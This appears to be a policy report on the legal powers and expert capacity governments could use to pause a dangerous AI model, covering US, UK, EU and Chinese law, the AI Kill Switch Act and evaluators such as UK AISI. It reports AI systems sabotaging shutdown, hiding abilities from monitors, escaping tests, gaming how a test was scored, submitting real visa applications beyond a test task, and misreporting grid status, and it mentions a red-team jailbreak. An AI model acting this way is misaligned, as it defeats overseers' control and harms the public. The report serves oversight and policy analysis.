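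| Power | Legal test | Who invokes it | What it permits | How long it lasts and who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Emergencies Act | The president judges that there is a national emergency | President | Nothing by itself; it opens powers in other laws that the president names | One year, renewable; the president can end it, or Congress by a resolution he can veto |
| US International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad | President | Blocking or banning dealings in which foreigners have an interest | As long as the declared emergency |
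| US Defense Production Act, Title I | The president judges it necessary or appropriate for national defence | President, or a department acting for him | Putting government orders first; allocating materials, services and facilities | No general limit on an order; the president can end it, and Congress must keep renewing the law |
| US Export Control Reform Act | A risk to national security or foreign policy | Commerce Department | Requiring a licence to send an item abroad or share it with foreigners | No fixed limit; the department can withdraw it |
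| US Stafford Act (emergency declaration) | States need federal help to save lives or avert a catastrophe | President, usually at a governor's request | Money, staff and supplies | No fixed limit; the president decides |
| CISA emergency directive | A known or reasonably suspected threat to a federal agency's systems | Homeland Security Secretary, in practice through CISA | Ordering civilian agencies to repair or disconnect systems | Until CISA closes it |
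| California Emergency Services Act | Disaster or "extreme peril" to people and property | Governor | Suspending some state rules; commandeering private property for payment | No fixed limit; the governor or the legislature can end it |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | An emergency is happening or about to happen, the need is urgent, and existing law may be too slow or weak | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if that would take too long | Almost anything an Act of Parliament could do | 30 days, or 7 days after ministers present the rules if Parliament has not approved them; Parliament can end them sooner |
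| EU AI Act | A breach of the Act, or "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk | European Commission | Demanding information, testing models, requiring safeguards, restricting or recalling a model | No fixed limit; the Commission or the EU courts can end it |
| China's Emergency Response Law | A sudden event that causes or may cause serious harm to society | Governments from county level up to the State Council, China's cabinet | Closing sites, halting activities, requisitioning property | Until the responsible government judges the danger over |

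### Why a declaration would not be enough

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that only the president can formally declare one, so the speech did not change the law. Sanders wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His bill had not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September, though he plans to bring it back in January.

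A presidential emergency declaration would not by itself stop a model either. It only lets the president use powers that Congress has granted in other laws, none of which were written with AI models in mind. The closest fit is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most American sanctions.

The main obstacle to using IEEPA here is that it requires a foreign threat, and the model and the company are both American. A president could try to meet this requirement by declaring that foreign spies are likely to steal the weights. Large AI companies often have foreign investors, which might satisfy the separate requirement of a foreign interest in the property. But the president can use IEEPA only against the declared threat. A threat of theft would support an order to guard the weights better, but it would be a poor basis for stopping American engineers from running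 the model in an American data centre.

In its latest ruling on IEEPA, *Learning Resources v. Trump* (20 February 2026), the Supreme Court held that the president cannot use the law to impose tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), the majority concluded that none of the statute's verbs, such as "regulate", "prevent" and "prohibit", covers raising revenue. That reasoning does not rule out a pause, which raises no revenue. However, the Court described the other verbs as ways of sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and a company testing a model in its own building is not obviously engaged in foreign commerce.

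Chief Justice John Roberts also relied on the "major questions doctrine", which requires clear permission from Congress for executive measures of extraordinary economic or political significance. He found it telling that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs between 1977 and 2025. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, so it does not bind lower courts, but a developer could make the same argument about the first use of IEEPA against a domestic model. The developer could also argue that model weights fall under IEEPA's exemption for "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok.

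### Export controls without an export

The government can use export-control law without declaring an emergency. The Commerce Department can write to a single company and require a licence for a named item without first publishing a rule, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Such a letter could stop the company from copying the unreleased model's weights to a data centre abroad.

Export controls could also restrict access by the company's own foreign employees, because the rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Greenberg Traurig warns that this access can be indirect, for instance when a foreign employee uses an internal tool or an automated agent that passes requests to the model. The company could still argue that using a model remotely, without receiving its weights, is not an export.

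Even if the company accepted the government's reading, the letter would not cause a pause. Anthropic shut out everyone in June because it could not check its customers' nationality, but an employer can find out which of its staff are foreign. The company could lock out those employees and let the Americans keep working. Losing many researchers might slow the work, but the dangerous model would still be running.

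### Demanding information and priority

Congress wrote the Defense Production Act of 1950 to increase production, and it gives the government much less power to stop it. Under Title I, the government could require a security firm or cloud provider to put work on protecting power grids ahead of work for other customers. A president might also try to "allocate" the developer's computers to that work for two weeks, leaving none to run the model. No president has used the Act this way against an AI company, and a judge might see the order as a disguised shutdown.

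The Act's provisions on information would probably be more useful in the first few days. They let the government demand records, take sworn testimony and inspect premises when necessary to administer the Act. Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Act for its reporting requirement. Officials could use the Act on the first day to get the company's test results, though the company could object that the request falls outside the Act's purposes.

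The Act also lets competing companies make voluntary agreements, with some protection from competition law, once the president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. President Trump made a finding in those words in a memorandum on munitions and supply chains on 11 June 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Developers might use such an agreement to coordinate their safeguards, but negotiating and approving one would probably take weeks.

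The original Act allowed the government to requisition property, which could have included computers. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. President Harry Truman's lawyers had considered it too cumbersome for a crisis. In April 1952 Truman seized the country's steel mills without using it, to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. A president who seized a data centre today would have that ruling against him and could not rely on the Act for a requisition power.

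Officials may not be able to count on the rest of the Act either. Most of it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that in early September Trump signed a stopgap law that funds the government until 11 December. The text published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) extends the Defense Production Act, apparently to the same date as the surrounding provisions. The Act had already lapsed from October to November 2025. A few provisions, including the one on voluntary agreements, do not expire with the rest.

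A longer extension might come with tighter conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill, H.R. 7688, that would renew the Act until September 2031 but limit Title I's priority powers to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. Under the bill, a president who wanted to put grid repairs first would have to declare a national emergency over the AI model, unless one of the other two declarations fitted.

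### Repairs, relief and the states

CISA could protect federal systems within hours by ordering civilian agencies to install a fix or disconnect a vulnerable machine. It has no such authority over the developer or the power companies that the model could attack. A directive would also achieve little until the developer disclosed which flaws the model had found.

The Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, lets the president send money and staff but gives no control over private companies. Its definition of an emergency includes averting the threat of a catastrophe, so a president could probably invoke it before any harm occurred. If an attack seemed likely, the president could sensibly use it to help states prepare hospitals and backup generators.

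California may have the broadest formal power, which matters because several of the largest American developers have their headquarters there. During a state of emergency, the governor can commandeer private property he considers necessary for the response, if the state pays for it. He would first have to find "extreme peril", which is hard to show while the model is secure and has harmed nobody. The federal government might also object to a state taking over a matter of national security. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress should control a technology so central to security and foreign relations.

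### The same case in Britain

If the company were based in Britain, as Google DeepMind is, ministers could consider using the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The Act's definition of an emergency includes threats of serious damage to human welfare, such as loss of life or disruption to energy supplies. Ministers can make regulations to prevent or respond to an emergency, and these can ban an activity or allow property to be confiscated. The regulations can last up to 30 days, which would be long enough for a two-week ban on running a named model.

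Ministers would have difficulty meeting the requirement that the emergency be "about to occur", because a model on a well-guarded computer might never attack anything. Their case would be much stronger if the company also reported that the model had tried to copy itself elsewhere or that intruders had reached its network. They would also have to show that the ban was proportionate and that other laws might be too slow or ineffective.

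Parliament votes on emergency regulations soon after ministers make them, and judges can strike down any that breach human rights. The Act also bars ministers from creating offences that carry more than three months in prison. That penalty might not deter a very rich company, but ministers could have officials take control of its machines. No government has used these powers, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so ministers would be arguing about an untested law with little time to act.

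### The same case in the European Union

The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. It can also test a model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. If testing raises serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

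These powers work best against a model that people are already using. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a French developer such as Mistral could argue that its unreleased model is outside the Commission's reach. The developer's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk may cover some work before release, and the Commission could use them to ask for information. The Commission could also warn that it would block a European launch. None of these powers clearly lets it switch off a model used only inside the company.

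The procedure is also slow for an emergency, because the Commission would normally ask for information, evaluate the model and talk to the company before imposing a measure. Member states remain responsible for national security, so the French government could use its own emergency laws without waiting for the Commission.

### The same case in China

China's Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health events and "social security" events, a category concerned with public order. It doesn't list AI, but officials could treat the model as a potential accident or a threat to public order. Because the law includes events that may cause serious harm, they would not have to wait for an attack.

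Officials can issue warnings at four levels, from blue to red. At the higher levels they can guard important sites and close or restrict endangered places, and once an event has begun they can halt activities that might make it worse. The law requires them to choose the measure that harms people's rights least, and to return or pay for requisitioned property. But the government that imposes a measure also decides when the danger has passed, and a company has few realistic ways to get the measure lifted sooner.

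China's generative AI rules exempt research, so they would not normally cover an unreleased model from a company such as DeepSeek. The emergency law gives local and national officials a legal basis for the two-week pause, though they could still lose time deciding which level of government should lead.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would change

Roll Call's July article *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that, without a federal framework, AI in the United States remains subject to state laws and general-purpose statutes. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, which would create the shutdown power that the country lacks. A supporter quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, published by Lieu's office, argues that no law guarantees the largest developers can shut down a system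 that escapes human control.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a system if its training used more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would require such companies to keep the ability to stop the system, cut off users and suspend suspicious accounts. The department would have 90 days to write those rules and would update the definitions every year.

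A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or from a shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

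If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that such an incident had occurred, he could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had complied, and officials would check. It would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

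Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the $20 million fine would be ruinous. A company earning $50 billion a year earns $137 million a day and might be able to pay. The department would have to hold a hearing before imposing a fine, so in the first days it would depend more on the Attorney General asking a court to enforce the order.

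The bill would not help with the unreleased model. As under California's SB 53, finding a dangerous ability in an orderly test is not an incident, so the Secretary would have no basis for an order. If each model counts as a separate technology, the revenue test would also exclude even a newly launched model at first, because it would have earned nothing in the previous year. The department could probably fix that when it updated the definitions, but not within days.

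All four kinds of incident must also occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not cover the kind of event that prompted it. The department could reasonably answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that agents that have broken into another company are no longer in one. Congress could settle the question by adding that the exclusion ends when a system leaves its test environment.

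The exclusion is there because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and a law that treated every provoked failure as an incident would discourage them from looking for it. Congress would need a separate, weaker power to cover the unreleased model as well, such as the power to impose a short pause when a developer reports that a model has crossed a threshold. In late November the bill was still in committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended on 3 January.

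### The case against broad emergency powers

A pause power could itself do harm. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a US law meant to mobilise industry for war into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. Since 2020 presidents have invoked it for vaccines, clean energy and natural gas. The meaning of "AI safety" could expand in the same way, so that a government uses a power meant for models that attack power grids against models that embarrass it.

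Emergencies also tend to last. The one President Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later, because each president renewed it. A president can renew an emergency with one signature, but Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end one the president wants to keep.

A president could also use the power against companies he dislikes. The Fable 5 order came during the administration's dispute with Anthropic. The timing does not prove a political motive, but without a published standard, outsiders could not check whether the Commerce Department would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

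Courts may not stop a government action before it does damage. A two-week shutdown would be over before most courts ruled on it. Congress also exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary judicial review, though a company can still bring constitutional claims. Even a ruling against the government may not bring immediate relief. Trump announced the first of the IEEPA tariffs on 1 February 2025, and lower courts that found them unlawful let them stay in force until the Supreme Court ruled more than a year later.

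A sunset clause, the usual reply, may take a power away from the government in the middle of a crisis if the whole statute expires. The Defense Production Act and the law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats both run only to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that 35 business associations asked for ten more years, arguing that companies share information faster when they are sure of their legal position. Government funding expires on the same day, as Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) explains, so these powers can get caught up in unrelated spending disputes.

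A better design keeps the statute permanent and makes each order expire, as the British Act does. Similarly, an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) would stop a president from using the Defense Production Act to control the civilian distribution of a material for more than a year, with one extension of up to 180 days if the president reports to Congress that it is essential. A year is far too long for a disputed AI test, but the same rule could work with a limit of days.

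Legislative approval also helps, but less than it seems to. Lawmakers usually know less than the ministers asking for their support, especially if the evidence is secret, and a British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons. But a vote still forces ministers to explain their decisions within days. In the United States, reformers have proposed that national emergencies end after 30 days unless Congress approves them, which would remove the president's advantage in renewals.

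The strongest argument for narrow statutes is that a government without a suitable power may act anyway. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls through a Commerce Department letter that set no deadline and gave Anthropic little recourse. Under the proposed Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would have to identify a specific incident, report to Congress and defend the order before an appeals court. A jailbreak like the one in Fable 5 would probably not qualify. But the bill would not change export-control law, so the department could send the same letter again.

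## Who could judge the claim, and how quickly?

A government that paused a model for two weeks would need people who could check the danger in that time. They would have to determine whether the model has the claimed ability, whether it works outside a test, who else has a similar model or soon will, and whether the safeguards work. Even if the ability is real, a new restriction may be unnecessary if several public models already have it.

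Assessors need access to the model, preferably both with and without its safeguards, and enough computing power to run it many times. They also need specialists in the relevant field. For example, they would need a virologist to tell whether a model's laboratory advice would work. If the answer depends on secrets, such as which power stations run a vulnerable program, the assessors also need security clearances.

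### How UK AISI tested Mythos Preview

UK AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced the model. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. The findings do not state when testing began, so the work may have taken longer than six days.

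The main test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

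The testers told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. Ten attempts could use a billion tokens at the institute's limit for such simulations.

Ten attempts can show that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work. If the attempts were independent, 3 successes in 10 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Failures are even weaker evidence, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row.

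UK AISI was quick partly because it had its tests ready. It has run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with older models straight away, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out in *That Mythos moment*.

Part of the result was out of date within about a month, when the institute tested a newer version that also solved its second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies this version as the one Anthropic had given its partners on the day of the announcement. If that is right, UK AISI's first findings described a weaker model than the one companies were already using. Assessors should therefore check which version they have before they start, and repeat the main tests whenever the developer changes it.

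### What the test left open

UK AISI's simulations had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could conclude only that Mythos Preview was able to attack small, poorly defended networks once inside. It could not say how the model would do against well-defended networks.

Epoch AI came closer to an answer on 11 June, 65 days after the announcement. It combined about fifteen cyber tests, which mostly measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. On the combined scale, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

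There was weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was also much better at finding unknown flaws. Together, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so they might have found many of these flaws with an older model and the same credits. In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

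By mid-May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's first result on the 32-step attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). A restriction on Mythos Preview alone would soon have covered only one of two models capable of that result.

Testers can find a weak safeguard much faster. UK AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. A safeguard that withstands six hours of attacks may still fail later, so officials need to decide beforehand how much testing is enough.

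Explaining an incident takes longer than testing an ability. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research published their independent reports on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. They had to reconstruct what about 1,200 agents had done and why, whereas UK AISI could run tests it already had. METR found that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. In a similar incident, a government would have to make its first decisions without that explanation.

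### The permanent staff

Few government bodies could do this work. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, puts CAISI's staff at slightly over 20. The table compares CAISI with three other bodies.

| Body | Staff | Money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Slightly over 20 in late 2025 | $10 million for 2026, plus about $5 million a year from a loan | Voluntary |
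| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year, with a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | Voluntary |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, in all roles | Part of the European Commission's budget | Can be compulsory for models on the EU market |
| NSA AI Security Center | Secret | Secret | Voluntary |

The Commission's figure for the EU includes lawyers, economists and administrators, so the number of people who could test a model is much smaller. However, the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf.

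Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. UK AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October, the British government announced another £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

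However, UK AISI depends on American companies for access to the models it tests. In September Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Press reports said the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was finished. In October a minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list every model (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

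The NSA has some of the US government's best cyber specialists, and its AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations. O'Brien and colleagues found it hard to estimate how many AI experts the agency has. The agency's hacking skills would be of limited use if the danger were a pathogen. In that case, the government could turn to the Energy Department's national laboratories, which have biologists, chemists, classified facilities and some of the world's largest supercomputers. One official told the researchers that the laboratories had more AI expertise than people realised but also had trouble recruiting.

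CISA, which lost about a third of its staff in a year, would have to help turn any cyber findings into repairs. By June 2026 it was on its third acting director, according to Horizon.

### CAISI's uncertain position

CAISI's staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer describes the center's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. But no federal agency or AI company has to act on CAISI's findings. The center seems to have tested Fable 5 days before the Commerce Department took the model offline in June, and Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

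Executive Order 14409 left CAISI with little say over which models the NSA classifies as "covered", because officials need only consult CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), on the test and the framework. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should run the evaluations. Also in June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

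CAISI has also lost two directors in a year. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it still had no permanent head. The administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Some critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Reporting directly to the White House would save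 time in an emergency, but while CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether its findings arrive there unchanged.

A bill that a House committee approved unanimously would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A permanent legal basis might help recruitment as much as the money, since few specialists will leave a secure job for an office whose role may change within months.

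### Why emergency hiring takes months

Surge capacity means being able to bring outside experts into government within days for a limited period. O'Brien and colleagues wrote their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Institute for Law & AI and Cambridge ERA. It describes seven crises that could happen within two to five years:

- A public model pieces together secret details of American spy satellites from open sources.
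- A military warning system raises false alarms and gets around the human checks on them.
- A foreign state activates a hidden flaw in the AI that defends the power grid.
- An AI system built for espionage escapes from a test and copies itself across the internet.
- Hackers steal and publish a model that is good at biological design.
- Someone uses a jailbroken model to make a new pathogen.
- An AI agent designs a lasting poison and tries to have people put it in a reservoir.

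In the power grid case, operators notice odd fluctuations while the AI reports that all is well. Leaving it running may help the attackers, but switching it off would deprive the operators of their best view of the grid during a possible attack. To advise them, experts would have to examine the system's records, search the model for the hidden flaw and design a way for people to override it while the power stayed on.

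The report divides the experts needed in such crises into eight groups, from specialists in data tampering to engineers who can shut down hardware. People who test and attack models are the only group it lists for all seven crises. This is a good reason to employ more of them permanently and keep the others on call. The researchers, however, put more weight on temporary help, because hundreds of permanent specialists at competitive salaries would cost too much and companies usually have the most current knowledge.

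American agencies have three promising ways to hire outsiders for a short time, each with a serious limit:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency share the cost of a borrowed expert with the expert's employer, but excludes for-profit companies.
- Expert and consultant appointments can bring in company staff, but not to do work that regular employees already do.
- Schedule A appointments allow a wider range of work, but the agency cannot share the cost, and government pay is far below what AI companies offer.

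Even these routes routinely take three to six months. An expert whose hiring began on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would have started work between July and October. By then the Commerce Department had imposed and lifted its controls on Fable 5.

Security clearances can take longer still. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret one with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to over a year. Only citizens can get the clearances that much of this work would require, which rules out many AI specialists working in the United States. Past drug use may disqualify others or put them off applying.

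Employers may also refuse to lend people. If a flaw affected every major model, each company would want its best engineers working on its own models. And agencies could compete for the same few experts, because the government has no complete list of the cleared AI specialists it already employs.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend starting with such a list. They also propose:

- a reserve corps of experts whom the government has already vetted and cleared
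- contracts that keep specialists on call
- a new authority for hiring from companies
- faster clearances, with more consistent rules on past drug use
- recruiters who know enough about AI to judge a candidate

They think only the reserve corps might be enough by itself. Its members would train together and have pay and job protection like those of military reservists. Joint training matters because few people know both AI and another field. An AI engineer and a biologist who first meet in a crisis may not learn to understand each other before it ends.

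### The reserve and the fellowships

The Trump administration has adopted the idea of a reserve. Its June memorandum, NSPM-11, told the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, to create an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. Horizon describes this as a vetted pool of outside experts whom the government can call on. The reserve would save months only if its members already had clearances, had resolved any conflicts of interest, and had their employers' consent. Otherwise officials would know whom to call but would still have to wait for them.

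The personnel office also runs Tech Force, a programme launched in 2025 that places technologists in government temporarily. Executive Order 14409 directs the office to use it to hire more cybersecurity staff. The office's director, Scott Kupor, is a vice chair of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The role gives him a good opportunity to press agencies to use the reserve.

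Horizon announced its own AI Rapid Response Fellowship in June, to place technical and policy specialists in federal offices sooner than usual. Tech Force and the fellowship can fill vacancies before a crisis, and their members could later join the reserve, but neither program can bring in fifty experts within days.

Agencies also have to keep the people they recruit. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, and some have since left. Temporary experts also need permanent staff who can manage them and know how the government works. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes making CAISI the government's centre of technical expertise and the lead agency on AI risks, which would give temporary experts an obvious place to report.

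### Experts with a stake in the answer

Many of the people best able to judge a frontier model work for its developer or a competitor, and often own shares in their employer. An Anthropic engineer could lose money if the government restricted an Anthropic model, while an OpenAI engineer might gain. But the OpenAI engineer could also have a reason to play down the danger if a strict ruling might apply to OpenAI next.

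Federal rules deal with this partly by requiring some officials to sell their shares, and can also limit the work people do after leaving government. These conditions may be acceptable for a permanent job but are much harder to accept for a few weeks' service. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined the British government's effort in 2023. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of that year and, as of 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion. UK AISI staff below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down far larger offers from AI companies.

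Excluding everyone with industry experience would remove much of the knowledge that makes an assessment useful. UK AISI's chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. A former employer can also count against a candidate for political reasons. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns from CAISI partly because the White House was hostile to Anthropic.

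Private testing firms have a conflict of interest if the developer hires them. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that claims about AI safety still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. This body could prepare a list of approved testers before a crisis, though someone would still have to check its members for conflicts of interest.

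In an emergency, the developer's engineers, who know the model best, could help testers run it and answer their questions. A government could leave the judgment to permanent staff, national laboratories and reservists with no financial interest in the developer or its direct competitors. The EU similarly requires members of the scientific panel that advises the AI Office to be independent of AI providers. Reservists could declare their shareholdings and employers when they join and update the declarations every year, so that officials would already know whom to exclude when an alarm came.

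## Who would take charge, and could plans for cyber attacks serve?

Once experts have judged a model dangerous, someone has to decide how to respond and tell each agency its role. The United States has a written procedure for doing this during a cyber attack but no public equivalent for a sudden leap in AI capability, so in 2026 officials worked out who was in charge as they went along.

### Who decided in Washington

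When a crisis involves several departments, the National Security Council (NSC) normally brings them together on the president's behalf. It had little to do with the AI decisions of 2026. According to Horizon, the NSC's cyber staff were not central to drafting Executive Order 14409, and the order gives the council no role. The companion memorandum, NSPM-11, calls for the National Security Adviser to review several documents before publication. Marco Rubio held that post while serving as Secretary of State.

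The White House chief of staff, the Treasury and the Office of the National Cyber Director mattered more. Chief of staff Susie Wiles took part in the meetings with Anthropic and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on how to respond to Mythos Preview, and both June directives give her a role in their main tasks. The Treasury had almost no part in AI policy before that spring. Bessent then summoned the banks, reportedly pressed for faster action on infrastructure outside finance, and won his department the lead on the new clearinghouse for software flaws. Under the order, other agencies consult the office of National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross at nearly every step.

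This division of work depended on who was interested and on the kind of danger. The Treasury looks after the security of banks, which are an obvious target for a model that is good at hacking. Different offices would probably take the lead on a model that was dangerous in biology, as Horizon points out. Even within cyber security, the lead shifted in June. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 went to Bessent, but the Commerce Department, which had only a consulting role under the order, took the model offline.

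Informal channels can be very fast, as that case showed, but they work best for people who already know the right officials. A hospital chain or a state governor with the same information might have spent days finding out whom to call.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". It answers to him and Wiles (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its chair, national intelligence director Jay Clayton, is a lawyer who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in the technology industry (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the government's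 personnel director.

Politico obtained the force's charter. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian account of Politico's report, says the force is to find ways for government and companies to prepare for threats to the country and respond to them better. The charter covers finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, and singles out biological threats and the water supply. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the force will also examine how companies report incidents and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. Hindustan Times adds that the charter raises the question of whether reporting should be legally required.

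The force had to deal with an incident before it formally met. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so it found the real one (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications.

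The next day the task force declared that AI companies had an obligation to report such incidents and repair the damage. Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026) reports that it named no penalties or means of enforcement. Eight days later Clayton gave a television interview, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that mandatory reporting was still under consideration. The later account is probably more accurate, because a task force cannot create a legal duty by issuing a statement.

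At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the force adopted its charter and asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists the report's three subjects: cyber security and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and control of models and accountability for them. David Sacks, who also advises the force, co-chairs the council. Its members include the investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, so some of the people assessing the risk stand to gain from AI's growth.

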